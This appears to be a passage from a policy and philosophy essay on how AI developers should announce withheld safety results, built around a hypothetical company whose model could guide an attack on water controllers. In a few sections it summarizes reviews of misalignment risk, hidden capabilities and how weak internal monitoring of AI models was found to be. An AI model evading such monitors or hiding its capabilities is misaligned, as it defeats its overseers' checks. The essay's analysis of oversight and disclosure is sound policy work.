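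Elster recommends a mixture for writing constitutions, with committees that meet in private and a full assembly that debates in public. People can discuss a question seriously in private, and the public debate ensures that any deal they have struck can withstand public scrutiny. Dunmore could do something similar by letting its testers argue in private and then publishing the decision and the reasons for it. When it later released the record of its deliberations, it could include the objections without the objectors' names. The town would then learn that someone had wanted to warn the utilities, and the tester would have less reason to fear saying so.

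## What a notice must contain, and who can check it

Suppose Dunmore's testers have argued in private, and the company has decided to publish a notice before the launch. The notice could be one sentence or several pages. Each addition lets outsiders do something they couldn't do before, but some additions also help attackers.

### Building up a notice

The shortest useful notice would be "We have withheld a test result." A resident would learn almost nothing from it, but a reporter or legislator would have something definite to ask about. Writing "we may withhold sensitive results" would not be enough, because any company could truthfully put that in every report, and readers would never learn whether it had withheld anything.

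Dunmore could also say what kind of thing it is withholding. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with passages removed, refers to one model only as "Model 2". Readers know the model exists, so they can ask about it. If Dunmore thinks the word "water" would help attackers too much, it can write "infrastructure" in public and give the utilities the narrower description privately.

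No one can tell how serious the result is from its subject alone. Dunmore could convey that without describing the attack if it had already published a scale of danger levels. Legislators could then learn roughly how worried Dunmore's own testers were from a statement such as "The result reached the second of our three levels."

The notice should also give a reason for each thing Dunmore withholds. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything about its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Both reasons are plausible, but this general statement doesn't tell a reader which one explains a particular gap in a report. If Dunmore has both a hazard reason and a commercial reason for withholding the transcripts, it should give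 both and say whether the hazard reason would be enough by itself. Otherwise, the utilities might repair every controller and find that Dunmore still withholds the transcripts for commercial reasons.

Citing a standing rule lets people check whether Dunmore is being consistent. If it published its rule about attack details a year ago, it can't have written the rule to suit this launch. People can also look at earlier cases. If Dunmore withheld details of an attack on power stations last spring and published them once the operators had a fix, the town has some idea of what to expect.

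Outsiders will also want to know who has read the full result, so they can ask someone other than Dunmore. "Independent experts have reviewed our decision" doesn't help them much. A better notice states who the experts are, whether they read the transcripts or only a summary, and whether they are free to disagree in public.

The last addition is a date for reviewing the decision. Without one, Dunmore can keep telling outsiders who ask for the transcripts that it is too soon. If the notice gives a date, people will notice if Dunmore doesn't review the decision by then. A condition such as "until defences exist" needs a date as well, because some utilities may never replace their controllers.

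Put together, Dunmore's notice might read:

> We have withheld one result from our tests of attacks on water systems. Publishing it would help attackers, and we would withhold it for that reason alone. We are applying the rule we published last year for handling attack details. Two outside reviewers and the state's cybersecurity office have read the full result. We will publish it on March 1 unless utilities are still replacing equipment. If we extend that date, we will announce it and explain why.

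The notice is short and doesn't name the controller or describe the method. Most of the work is in making it true, because Dunmore needs to have a rule, reviewers and a date before it can mention them in the notice.

### What California requires

California already requires part of such a notice in some documents. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI models. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. It also requires every developer of such models to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model.

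According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of the bill, developers may redact these documents only when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the unredacted information for five years.

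The permitted grounds cover hazard reasons and most commercial reasons but not reaction reasons. A developer that cut a passage because it would alarm legislators would have no lawful ground, although it might be able to call the passage a trade secret. The "character" of a redaction is roughly the kind of thing withheld, and its "justification" is the reason. The clause doesn't require a developer to cite a standing rule, name anyone who has read the passage or set a date for reviewing the decision. The framework must cover ten topics, from danger thresholds to the security of unreleased models, but the developer's rule for deciding what to publish isn't one of them.

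The duty to describe a redaction applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Some limit is sensible, because an exact description can reveal what was removed. Read strictly, this limit shortens a description but seldom eliminates it. If naming a brand of controller would be hazardous, the developer can still write that it has removed a test result about infrastructure. But the developer decides how much its own concerns permit, and it could read the limit loosely enough to write only "removed for security reasons".

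The duty to keep the full text lets a court or an investigator compare it with the published version. Five years may be too short, though, because utilities can run industrial equipment for much longer. Dunmore might still have a sound hazard reason for withholding the transcripts when its duty to keep them expired.

### Secrets outside the law's reach

The redaction clause applies only to documents that the law makes developers publish. A transparency report has to contain summaries of the developer's risk assessments and their results, and any summary leaves things out. Dunmore would have to describe what it removed if it wrote a paragraph about the pumps and then blacked it out, but not if it never wrote the paragraph. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the legislature had also dropped the testing disclosure requirements of an earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

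The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition might apply to a report that listed nine kinds of attack and left out the tenth. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Even that protection may not help the town, because the pump result may not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The committee's analysis describes such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. Dunmore's model guides a person through a cyberattack, and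 that person is in charge throughout, so the pump result seems to fall outside all three categories, even if the attack could kill more than 50 people.

The definition also affects Dunmore's eleven insiders. SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. It also protects those who report a breach of the law's disclosure rules. A tester who told the attorney general about the pumps might not qualify for either protection.

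Developers must disclose some other secrets to the state but not to the public. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish those assessments. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents, so people can learn that incidents happened but not which companies had them.

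If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer could therefore discover the theft of its most capable model and have no duty under this provision to tell even the state until someone was injured or killed.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 allowed "appropriate redactions" to protect interests such as public safety, trade secrets and personal privacy, and let state officials request a much fuller version than the public would get. Later amendments brought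 the act closer to California's law, so developers will probably write much the same explanation of their redactions for both states.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) divides the information differently. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show compliance with the EU's AI Act. A signatory gives the European AI Office its full safety report on a model, with redactions only where national security laws require them. The public may get a summary, from which the developer can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code doesn't require the developer to describe each removal.

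California requires developers to tell the public that a passage is missing and why, but they don't routinely have to send the passage to anyone who could check the reason. Under the EU code, developers give a regulator the passage but don't have to tell the public that they withheld it. Dunmore's town would do best under a combination of the two, because residents would learn that Dunmore had withheld something, and an official who had read it could say whether the stated reason was true.

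### Reviewers who read for the public

An outside reviewer can do some of that official's work by confirming that the notice describes the withheld material fairly and questioning the reason for withholding it. A reviewer who has read everything can also tell the public whether to be more or less worried than the published evidence suggests.

Pozen argues that a secret's depth depends on what types of people know about it as well as how many, which helps in choosing reviewers. He offers no formula for counting types, but in Dunmore's case one engineer from a water utility would probably contribute more than ten additional AI testers would. The engineer would know how long a town can manage without its pumps and would have no stake in the launch.

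By this standard, Anthropic's use of several kinds of evaluator is encouraging. Its October 2026 announcement names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, SecureBio, and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early discussions with others. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

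By then, METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In March, Anthropic gave METR its unredacted sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials, for review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) included a synopsis of what Anthropic was redacting from the public version, so readers could learn about the redactions from a reviewer that had seen the full text.

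### METR's review of October 2026

METR's next review of a redacted Anthropic report shows how much a reviewer can tell the public without revealing the redacted content. The August report argued that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic knew about. The report also describes how the company monitors the models its own staff use.

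Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

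The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that these examples had made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This let people who had read only the public version correct an overly favorable view of the monitoring without knowing what had happened in any of the examples.

No part of Dunmore's notice supplies this information. People can learn from it that something is missing, but not whether the missing material would change their minds or in which direction. The question "Is it better or worse than what you have published?" has only two possible answers, so answering it reveals at most one bit of information. An attacker can seldom do much with one bit, unless that bit is itself the secret, such as whether a particular attack works at all.

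The direction doesn't show the size of the difference, but METR's overall verdict gives some idea of it. A reader who has both can infer that the withheld examples were worse than the rest, but not bad enough to make METR reject the conclusion that the risk was low.

Dunmore could state the direction of the withheld result in its own notice by writing "The withheld result makes our model look more dangerous than the published results do." Legislators would probably learn more from that sentence than from anything else in the notice. They would have more reason to believe it if it came from a reviewer, although an admission of bad news is fairly credible even from the company. A claim that the withheld result is reassuring would be much more in need of a reviewer's check.

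### Who may redact, veto or delay

Companies can also withhold parts of what reviewers write. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the October review and to veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed these rights at the start of their review. They reported that Anthropic had made no redactions, and that its feedback had led to minor changes but none to their conclusions. Without that statement, readers couldn't have known whether Anthropic had cut anything.

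The statement doesn't remove the problem with a veto. A redacted review can include a note about its redactions, but a vetoed review is never published, and neither is its note. A veto therefore lets a company turn a reviewer's criticism into a deep secret. The company could reduce this danger by announcing each review when it begins, since people would then ask about any that never came out.

Under an arrangement Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR employees would work on its premises with access much like that of its own staff. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't block the conclusions they publish. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic describes these redactions as narrow. Its other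 evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If Dunmore persuaded a reviewer to delay by a month, its model would already be on sale when the town read the review.

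METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve its publication. The report opens by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions", implying that readers can mostly ignore the gaps. However, METR didn't design the pilot to hold the companies robustly to account.

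All these statements cover only information that the reviewers received. If a company never shows a reviewer its worst result, the reviewer can honestly report that no important redactions were made. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, makes a similar point about ordinary readers, who have to presume that Anthropic didn't silently leave out the worst. Giving reviewers access like an employee's helps, because people who work in the building and use the internal tools can come across things that nobody chose to send them.

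### When the reviewer and the company differ

In November, METR published a second review of the August report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the section on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR the private version of the report and extensive other data for the review. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

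*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the report. The public version described AI as making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

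The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. Anthropic had withheld its doubt about the estimate, and knowing about that doubt seems unlikely to help an attacker. It seems more likely that Anthropic withheld it for commercial reasons or out of concern about how people would react. A rule requiring a separate reason for each redaction would have made Anthropic choose one for this passage.

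Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. That will be true of any review of secret material, so people have to decide how far to trust the reviewer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that they shouldn't trust METR in this role. Gyges wrote it a month before Anthropic announced its terms. It responds to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

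Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for the job and isn't independent enough. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. On independence, METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw.

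Pozen's account most directly supports the objection about independence. People who share an office and friends with a company's staff are less different in type from that staff than their separate employer suggests. But METR's closeness to Anthropic hasn't kept it from criticising the company. It told the public that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked and that the company might have crossed its own threshold. Neither finding gave Anthropic much reason to end the arrangement, since METR agreed both times that the risk was low. A reviewer who thought a launch should stop would test the arrangement much harder.

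Anthropic can end METR's access because it granted that access voluntarily. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement in response to opposition. SB 53 still requires reporting on how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model, and large developers must describe their use of such evaluators in the framework. If Dunmore ended a reviewer's access, the public might eventually notice the change in those documents.

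A second reviewer would also make the first easier to trust. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If the state's engineers can rerun the pump test on their own replica, the town no longer has to rely on what one organisation thinks of Dunmore's transcripts.

### Proving later that nobody changed the text

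A reviewer's assurance helps while the content is secret. When Dunmore publishes the transcripts, the town will also want to know whether they are the same ones Dunmore had before the launch. Keeping the unredacted text, as California requires, doesn't prove that they are, because an edited file can look just like an original.

Dunmore could settle the matter with a cryptographic commitment. This uses a hash function, which turns a document of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. Changing one comma gives a completely different hash. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two documents with the same hash, or reconstruct a long and unpredictable document from its hash. Dunmore would publish the hash of the transcripts in its notice. When it released the transcripts, anyone could run the same function on them and check whether the result matched the published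 hash.

A plain hash doesn't protect a document that someone could guess. If the secret were simply the name of one of forty manufacturers, an attacker could hash all forty names and see which one matched. Dunmore would therefore add a long random number r to the document m and publish

c = H(r, m),

where H is the hash function. If r has 256 bits, there are about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so guessing the manufacturer no longer helps. Dunmore keeps r secret until it releases m, and then publishes both.

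Dunmore can also commit to many pages at once and release them separately. It hashes each page together with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. It puts that last hash in the notice. To prove that one page belongs to a file of 1,024 pages, it must supply the page, its random number and ten other hashes. It could publish the minutes of its decision in March and keep the attack secret for another year, and people could check that both came from the file it had before the launch.

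A commitment shows only that a text existed by a certain date and hasn't been altered since. The text may still be false or incomplete, and the commitment doesn't force Dunmore to release anything. A dishonest company could commit to both a flattering report and a damning one, then publish whichever suited it. Numbering the commitments in a public list would make this harder, because people could see that one had never been opened. A reviewer could also read the transcripts, compute their hash, and publicly confirm that it matched the one in the notice. This would prevent Dunmore from showing the reviewer one file and the public another.

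Anthropic has used commitments for flaws in other people's software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), it published hashes of documents about vulnerabilities that it couldn't yet safely describe, and promised to release the documents after completing the process of disclosing the flaws to those responsible for the software. Those findings showed how capable its model was, so Anthropic had good reason to want to prove them later. A commitment would benefit the public more if it covered a result that the company might later be tempted to rewrite, such as the examples of weak monitoring that METR read.

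## When announcing a secret would give it away

Anyone who sees the hash in Dunmore's notice learns that Dunmore has a document worth protecting, though nothing about what the transcripts contain. This is usually harmless, and the best argument against always requiring a notice rests on the cases where it does harm. Thompson accepted that such cases exist. Pozen quotes his remark that even general publicity "would destroy" the effectiveness of some policies, and adds that Thompson gave no examples.

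### How a notice can help an attacker

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He calls it a data hazard when the danger lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Dunmore's transcripts are a data hazard. A notice leaves out the specifics but can still be dangerous.

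Sometimes a general idea is dangerous even without the details, because a capable person can work them out alone. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. For example, knowing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes someone else more likely to succeed in building one. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which can arise even when the idea is already public. An attacker has to search through many ways to do harm to find one that works, so anything that points him toward a good one saves him time.

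An announcement can save an attacker a lot of time. Suppose he can test forty brands of pump controller at a rate of one a week, and thinks there is a 10% chance that one of them has a flaw he could use. He will need 20.5 weeks on average to find the flaw if it exists, and will waste forty weeks if it doesn't. That averages about 380 weeks of testing for each flaw found, so he will probably try something else. If Dunmore then announces that it is withholding an attack on water controllers, the attacker knows the flaw exists, and the average drops to 20.5 weeks.

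A vaguer notice helps him less. If it mentions only infrastructure, and he thinks there is a one-in-ten chance it refers to water, his estimate of the probability that one of the forty brands has a flaw rises from 10% to 19%.

| What Dunmore announces | Attacker's estimate that a flaw exists | Weeks of testing per flaw found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 380 |
| A result on infrastructure | 19% | 191 |
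| A result on water controllers | 100% | 20.5 |
| The brand of controller | 100% | 1 |

The figures are invented, but they show how much can depend on one word. The word "water" also helps the town's engineers, who only have to test the brand they own, so saying it is most dangerous when repairs take longer than the attacker's search. The word matters less when searching is quick, because an attacker who could test all forty brands in an afternoon would probably do so without a hint.

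The reason given for withholding information can also reveal part of it. In a draft notice, Dunmore promised to publish the result once utilities had finished replacing equipment. A careful reader could infer that the flaw is in the hardware, since utilities wouldn't replace a controller that a software update would fix.

Announcing that information is being withheld may also attract people who want to steal it. Bostrom points out that people can become targets just because they possess certain information, and that an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. To illustrate the attraction of secrets, he cites Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. But staying silent also carries this risk, because someone may discover the concealment anyway.

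Finally, outsiders can combine a notice with other facts. If Dunmore has recently bought pump controllers and advertised for a water engineer, even the word "infrastructure" may be enough to give the secret away. Intelligence agencies combine facts in this way, and Pozen accepts that hiding even the outline of a program can deprive an enemy of useful information. But he objects that the argument has no natural limit, since almost any fact might be the one somebody is missing. Hiding the facts also prevents citizens and allies from combining them and helping.

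### Neither confirming nor denying

Government agencies have a standard way of handling this problem. In the 1970s the CIA built a salvage ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In 1975 the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi requested records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed, and lawyers have called this a Glomar response ever since.

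Phillippi sued. An appeals court sent her case back in 1976 because the government had defended its answer with an affidavit from a different lawsuit. The same court eventually ruled for the CIA. American courts now accept Glomar responses where secrecy requires them, provided the agency justifies its refusal in as much detail as it can. But in a case that began in 2004, a federal judge refused to let the CIA and the Defense Department use the response to withhold material on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

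A Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies, protects a secret only if people with nothing to hide give it too. Suppose one developer in twenty has found an attack on water systems and refuses to say whether it has. If the other nineteen also refuse, an attacker learns nothing from a refusal, and the chance that any given developer has found an attack stays at 5%. If only a tenth of the others refuse and the rest truthfully answer that they have found nothing, a developer who refuses has about a 34% chance of having found one. If all the others answer, a refusal reveals that the developer has found an attack.

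This makes refusing to answer a burden for honest companies. A developer whose tests found nothing would like to tell its customers so, but each one that does makes the remaining refusals look more suspicious. Refusals would probably give way to disclosure, much as silence does in Milgrom's model, unless a law or an agreement among developers prohibited answering.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gosseries and Parr argue that Glomar responses can meet Kant's publicity test, even though the agency won't confirm or deny that a document exists, because the agency can publish a more general rule. The rule says that when the agency has a legitimate ground for denying access to a document, it may refuse to give that ground or confirm that the document exists if doing either would defeat the purpose of the denial. Publishing this rule doesn't defeat its purpose, because people who read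 it still can't tell which refusals conceal something.

A general enough rule can pass Kant's test too easily, but Gosseries and Parr add two conditions that make such a rule harder to abuse. The public must be able to debate which grounds for secrecy are legitimate, and there must be procedures for checking how officials use the rule. A court can do this checking for a government agency, but Dunmore would have to find someone else to do it.

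### An exception that Dunmore could announce

Following this reasoning, Dunmore could publish a rule before it tests anything, allowing it to hide even the existence of a result, but only when a notice would itself help attackers. The rule would name the people who decide and set a maximum period of silence. Every safety report would then carry the same sentence about attacks on infrastructure, whether or not Dunmore had found any.

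Readers would learn no more from such a sentence alone than from "we may withhold sensitive results", so Dunmore would have to add something they could eventually use. It could announce on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, how many results it had withheld in each broad category. The fixed dates matter because a notice published a week after a round of tests reveals which tests it concerns. The categories have to be broad because a count of one under "water systems" would be no safer than the notice Dunmore was trying to avoid.

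Pozen thinks delaying disclosure can be the best available option when telling people too early would ruin a policy. But if Dunmore launches in three weeks and publishes its count in five months, the town will learn of the secret too late to influence the launch. Delaying disclosure is much easier to defend if Dunmore also postpones the launch.

A more basic reason to postpone the launch is that it becomes harder to justify the more dangerous a notice would be. If Dunmore believes that one sentence about water controllers would give attackers the idea, it should be very worried about selling them a model that can explain the attack. Dunmore might reply that its model refuses most such requests, and that few people would think to ask about pumps without a hint. That may be true, but then the town's safety depends on none of Dunmore's customers having the idea themselves.

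While Dunmore stays silent, someone outside the company should read the result. Pozen recommends that government officials who can't tell the public in advance tell another branch of government, or if they can't do that, another agency, or at least other people in their own agency. Dunmore could likewise try the state's cybersecurity office first, then an independent reviewer, and only as a last resort a separate team of its own.

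Confidential review can be useful even if the reviewer rarely refuses. The American court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance approves almost every request, so critics call it a rubber stamp. Pozen answers that the court makes officials change some requests before approving them, and that officials justify their plans more carefully because they expect a review. He is less impressed by the briefings that George W. Bush's administration gave to eight congressional leaders. Officials often tried to stop the eight from sharing what they heard with other members or with staff who had security clearance, and the briefings produced little resistance. A reviewer at the cybersecurity office would need permission to consult a water engineer and a way to raise objections that Dunmore couldn't ignore.

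Pozen also considers secrets that officials believe they can't tell anyone. As a rule of thumb, he finds such a secret less objectionable when the officials have clear authority to act in the area, they face a crisis, their aims are narrow and uncontroversial, and disclosure could do severe harm. He says that afterwards they should acknowledge what they did as fully, widely and quickly as possible.

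Dunmore does badly on the first two points. Nobody has authorised it to decide what the town may know about its water, and a launch date isn't a crisis, although an attack already under way would be. Its aim is narrow and uncontroversial if it only wants to keep the method from attackers, but not if it also wants to launch on time. The harm from disclosure might well be severe. Dunmore can acknowledge the secret afterwards, so it could commit to doing so before it ever needs the exception.

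### Sidgwick's secret morality

Dunmore's exception has so far been public, because people would know that the company sometimes hides findings even if they didn't know when. Sidgwick's doctrine would let the company hide the exception too. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick wrote as a utilitarian, judging acts by their effects on everyone's happiness. Some acts do good if a few people do them and harm if many do. Secrecy can make such an act right if it stops the act from spreading. Sidgwick thought the same reasoning applied to the doctrine itself, since people who heard that secrecy could excuse an act might use secrecy to excuse their own acts. He concluded that those who believe the doctrine should keep it fairly quiet. Luban, whom Gosseries and Parr quote, calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

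Sidgwick compared celibacy with lying, since either would be a disaster if everyone practised it. He thought society could safely accept celibacy in public, because most people would still want to marry. But it couldn't safely accept lying, because the feeling against lying would fade once everyone regarded it as legitimate. Hiding a dangerous finding seems more like lying in this respect. If developers openly agreed that a company may stay silent whenever it thinks a notice would do harm, their reluctance to stay silent would probably weaken. A follower of Sidgwick at Dunmore might therefore hide the finding while publicly insisting that developers should always announce what they withhold.

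But Sidgwick's argument fits Dunmore less well than it seems to. He said that if everyone were an enlightened utilitarian, nobody could justify a lie while admitting that it would be harmful for others in the same position to lie too, because the liar would have no reason to expect the others to act differently. Dunmore's rivals are in nearly the same position, with similar staff and the same commercial pressure to launch. If secrecy looks right to Dunmore, it will look right to them too, and the practice won't remain rare.

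De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick against many critics, including Bernard Williams. Williams had called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it imagines an elite ruling by principles it doesn't share with its subjects. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that some acts are right only if virtually nobody finds out about them. They take this to follow from consequentialism, the broader view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. The idea is hard to dismiss altogether. If a notice about the pumps would certainly lead to a hundred deaths, and silence to none, few people would want Dunmore to publish it.

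People who publicly defend secret morality give their readers a reason to doubt their other advice. The economist Bryan Caplan suspected that Singer asks people to give less to charity than his principles require, to avoid putting them off, and cited the paper on secrecy as support. In *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Caplan says that an interview with Singer confirmed his suspicion. Whether or not Caplan is right, defending the doctrine invites such suspicion, so a developer that endorsed it could hardly expect people to believe its next reassuring safety report.

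In *Publicity in morality*, Hooker (2010) replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's criticism of his theory. Hooker is a rule-consequentialist, meaning roughly that he judges acts by the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. He thinks moral rules must be suitable for teaching and for justifying one's conduct to others, and a rule that works only while hidden is suitable for neither. He notes that his opponents also see strong reasons to support openness in most circumstances, so the dispute is about rare cases.

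Hooker also describes an odd result of judging every act, including blame and punishment, by its consequences. An act could be right even though other people would be right to punish it. Dunmore's silence might prevent an attack, for example, while a fine for it discourages companies with worse motives from staying silent. The result is still useful to legislators, who can require notices without first settling whether breaking the requirement could ever be right.

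### Eggleston's case against the publicity condition

Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that publicity is not a reasonable test of a moral theory at all, which goes further than defending secrecy in rare cases. Rawls's version of the test, the strictest, requires that everyone could accept the theory and openly acknowledge it to one another. The most lenient version rules out a theory only if, in some circumstances, the theory would require everybody to stop believing it. Eggleston attacks the most lenient version, so his arguments also count against Rawls's.

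Eggleston first considers how philosophers have defended the condition. Kurt Baier called "esoteric morality" a contradiction in terms. But even if the word "morality" excludes secret principles, that doesn't show that following them is wrong. Rawls called the condition reasonable, but a consequentialist can answer that it doesn't seem reasonable to her. One might also object that a theory that fails the condition recommends believing something false. Eggleston replies that a theory can recommend a belief because holding it does good, without implying that the belief is true.

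He then argues that the condition begs the question. Teaching or promoting a moral theory is an act, and moral theories disagree about how people should act. A consequentialist judges the teaching by its effects, and the condition assumes she is wrong to do so.

Eggleston's other argument is that the condition would rule out nearly every moral theory. For example, a theory might require people to prevent a disaster when they can do so with little sacrifice. If the only way to prevent one would also make everyone stop believing the theory, the theory would still require it and so would fail the condition. Even Kant's theory fails if someone must choose between lying and doing something that would make everyone abandon the theory. Eggleston admits that such situations are unlikely but thinks one possible case is enough.

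The charge of begging the question does little to weaken the case for Dunmore's notice, because that case rests on moral claims rather than on a formal condition that every moral theory must meet. The claims are that Dunmore is endangering people who haven't agreed to the risk, and that they can't hold it accountable without knowing about its decision. Eggleston allows claims like these to count against a theory if they form part of a rival moral view. A consequentialist can dispute them, but only on their merits.

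Eggleston's point about disasters is more troublesome. If Dunmore had to announce every withholding, whatever the consequences, an announcement could conceivably cause a catastrophe, so a sensible duty to announce needs an exception for such cases. But his argument doesn't show how common they are, or that Dunmore should be the one to identify them.

### Laws that only work in secret

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2018), in *Logically Private Laws*, is willing to leave such decisions to a few officials. He describes laws that would lose their value and soon cease to exist if people knew about them. Criminals would find ways around the laws, and citizens who benefited from them would lose their nerve and demand their repeal. MacIntosh thinks governments should enact such a law when it is part of an arrangement that is best for everyone but that some people would wreck through ignorance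 or weakness of will. He also allows secret laws in a conflict where no arrangement is best for everyone and each side is defending itself.

One of his examples comes from Canada, where capital punishment is illegal. He reports that the party leaders have long had a little-known pact never to let anyone propose bringing it back. They think a vote held soon after a horrible crime would not reflect what Canadians really want.

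MacIntosh admits that corrupt officials could use secret laws to benefit their friends. He suggests that elected representatives could oversee the laws confidentially, but thinks the best protection may be to educate future legislators well and elect people of good character. He adds that publicity is no guarantee against bad laws either, since a public can get used to almost anything.

His definition combines two reasons for secrecy, the danger of disclosure and the public's reaction to it. Dunmore could say both that attackers would exploit a notice and that the town would panic and demand a delay. The danger from attackers may justify some silence, but the town's reaction justifies it only if the town would be wrong, and Dunmore is badly placed to judge that because it wants to launch on time. The Canadian leaders may well be right about capital punishment, but a voter who disagrees can't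 hold them responsible for a pact she has never heard of, or reward or punish her representative for overseeing it. Dunmore has even less oversight, because nobody elected its directors.

### A company that sincerely expects harm

Suppose Dunmore's eleven insiders sincerely believe that any notice before the repairs would lead to an attack, and would announce the finding tomorrow if they thought it safe. Sidgwick's defenders would ask them to act on their best estimate of the consequences. Luban objects that the people in charge don't necessarily know better than anyone else, and their sincerity doesn't change that.

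Pozen doubts two assumptions in the utilitarian case for deep secrets. One is that officials who keep them will reliably make better decisions than they would with outside help. The officials may instead reinforce one another's biases, and outsiders with useful knowledge won't come forward if they don't know there is anything to discuss. Dunmore's insiders might believe that repairs will take six months because none of them has repaired a pump.

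The other assumption is that the secret-keepers are pursuing the right goals. In Pozen's example, the health agency that has found a new virus may be uniquely good at predicting what an early warning would do to public health, but it has no special skill in weighing that against everything else people care about. Likewise, the insiders at Dunmore may know best what their model can do, but they aren't the best judges of whether the town would accept some extra risk of attack in return for the chance to store water and install manual valves.

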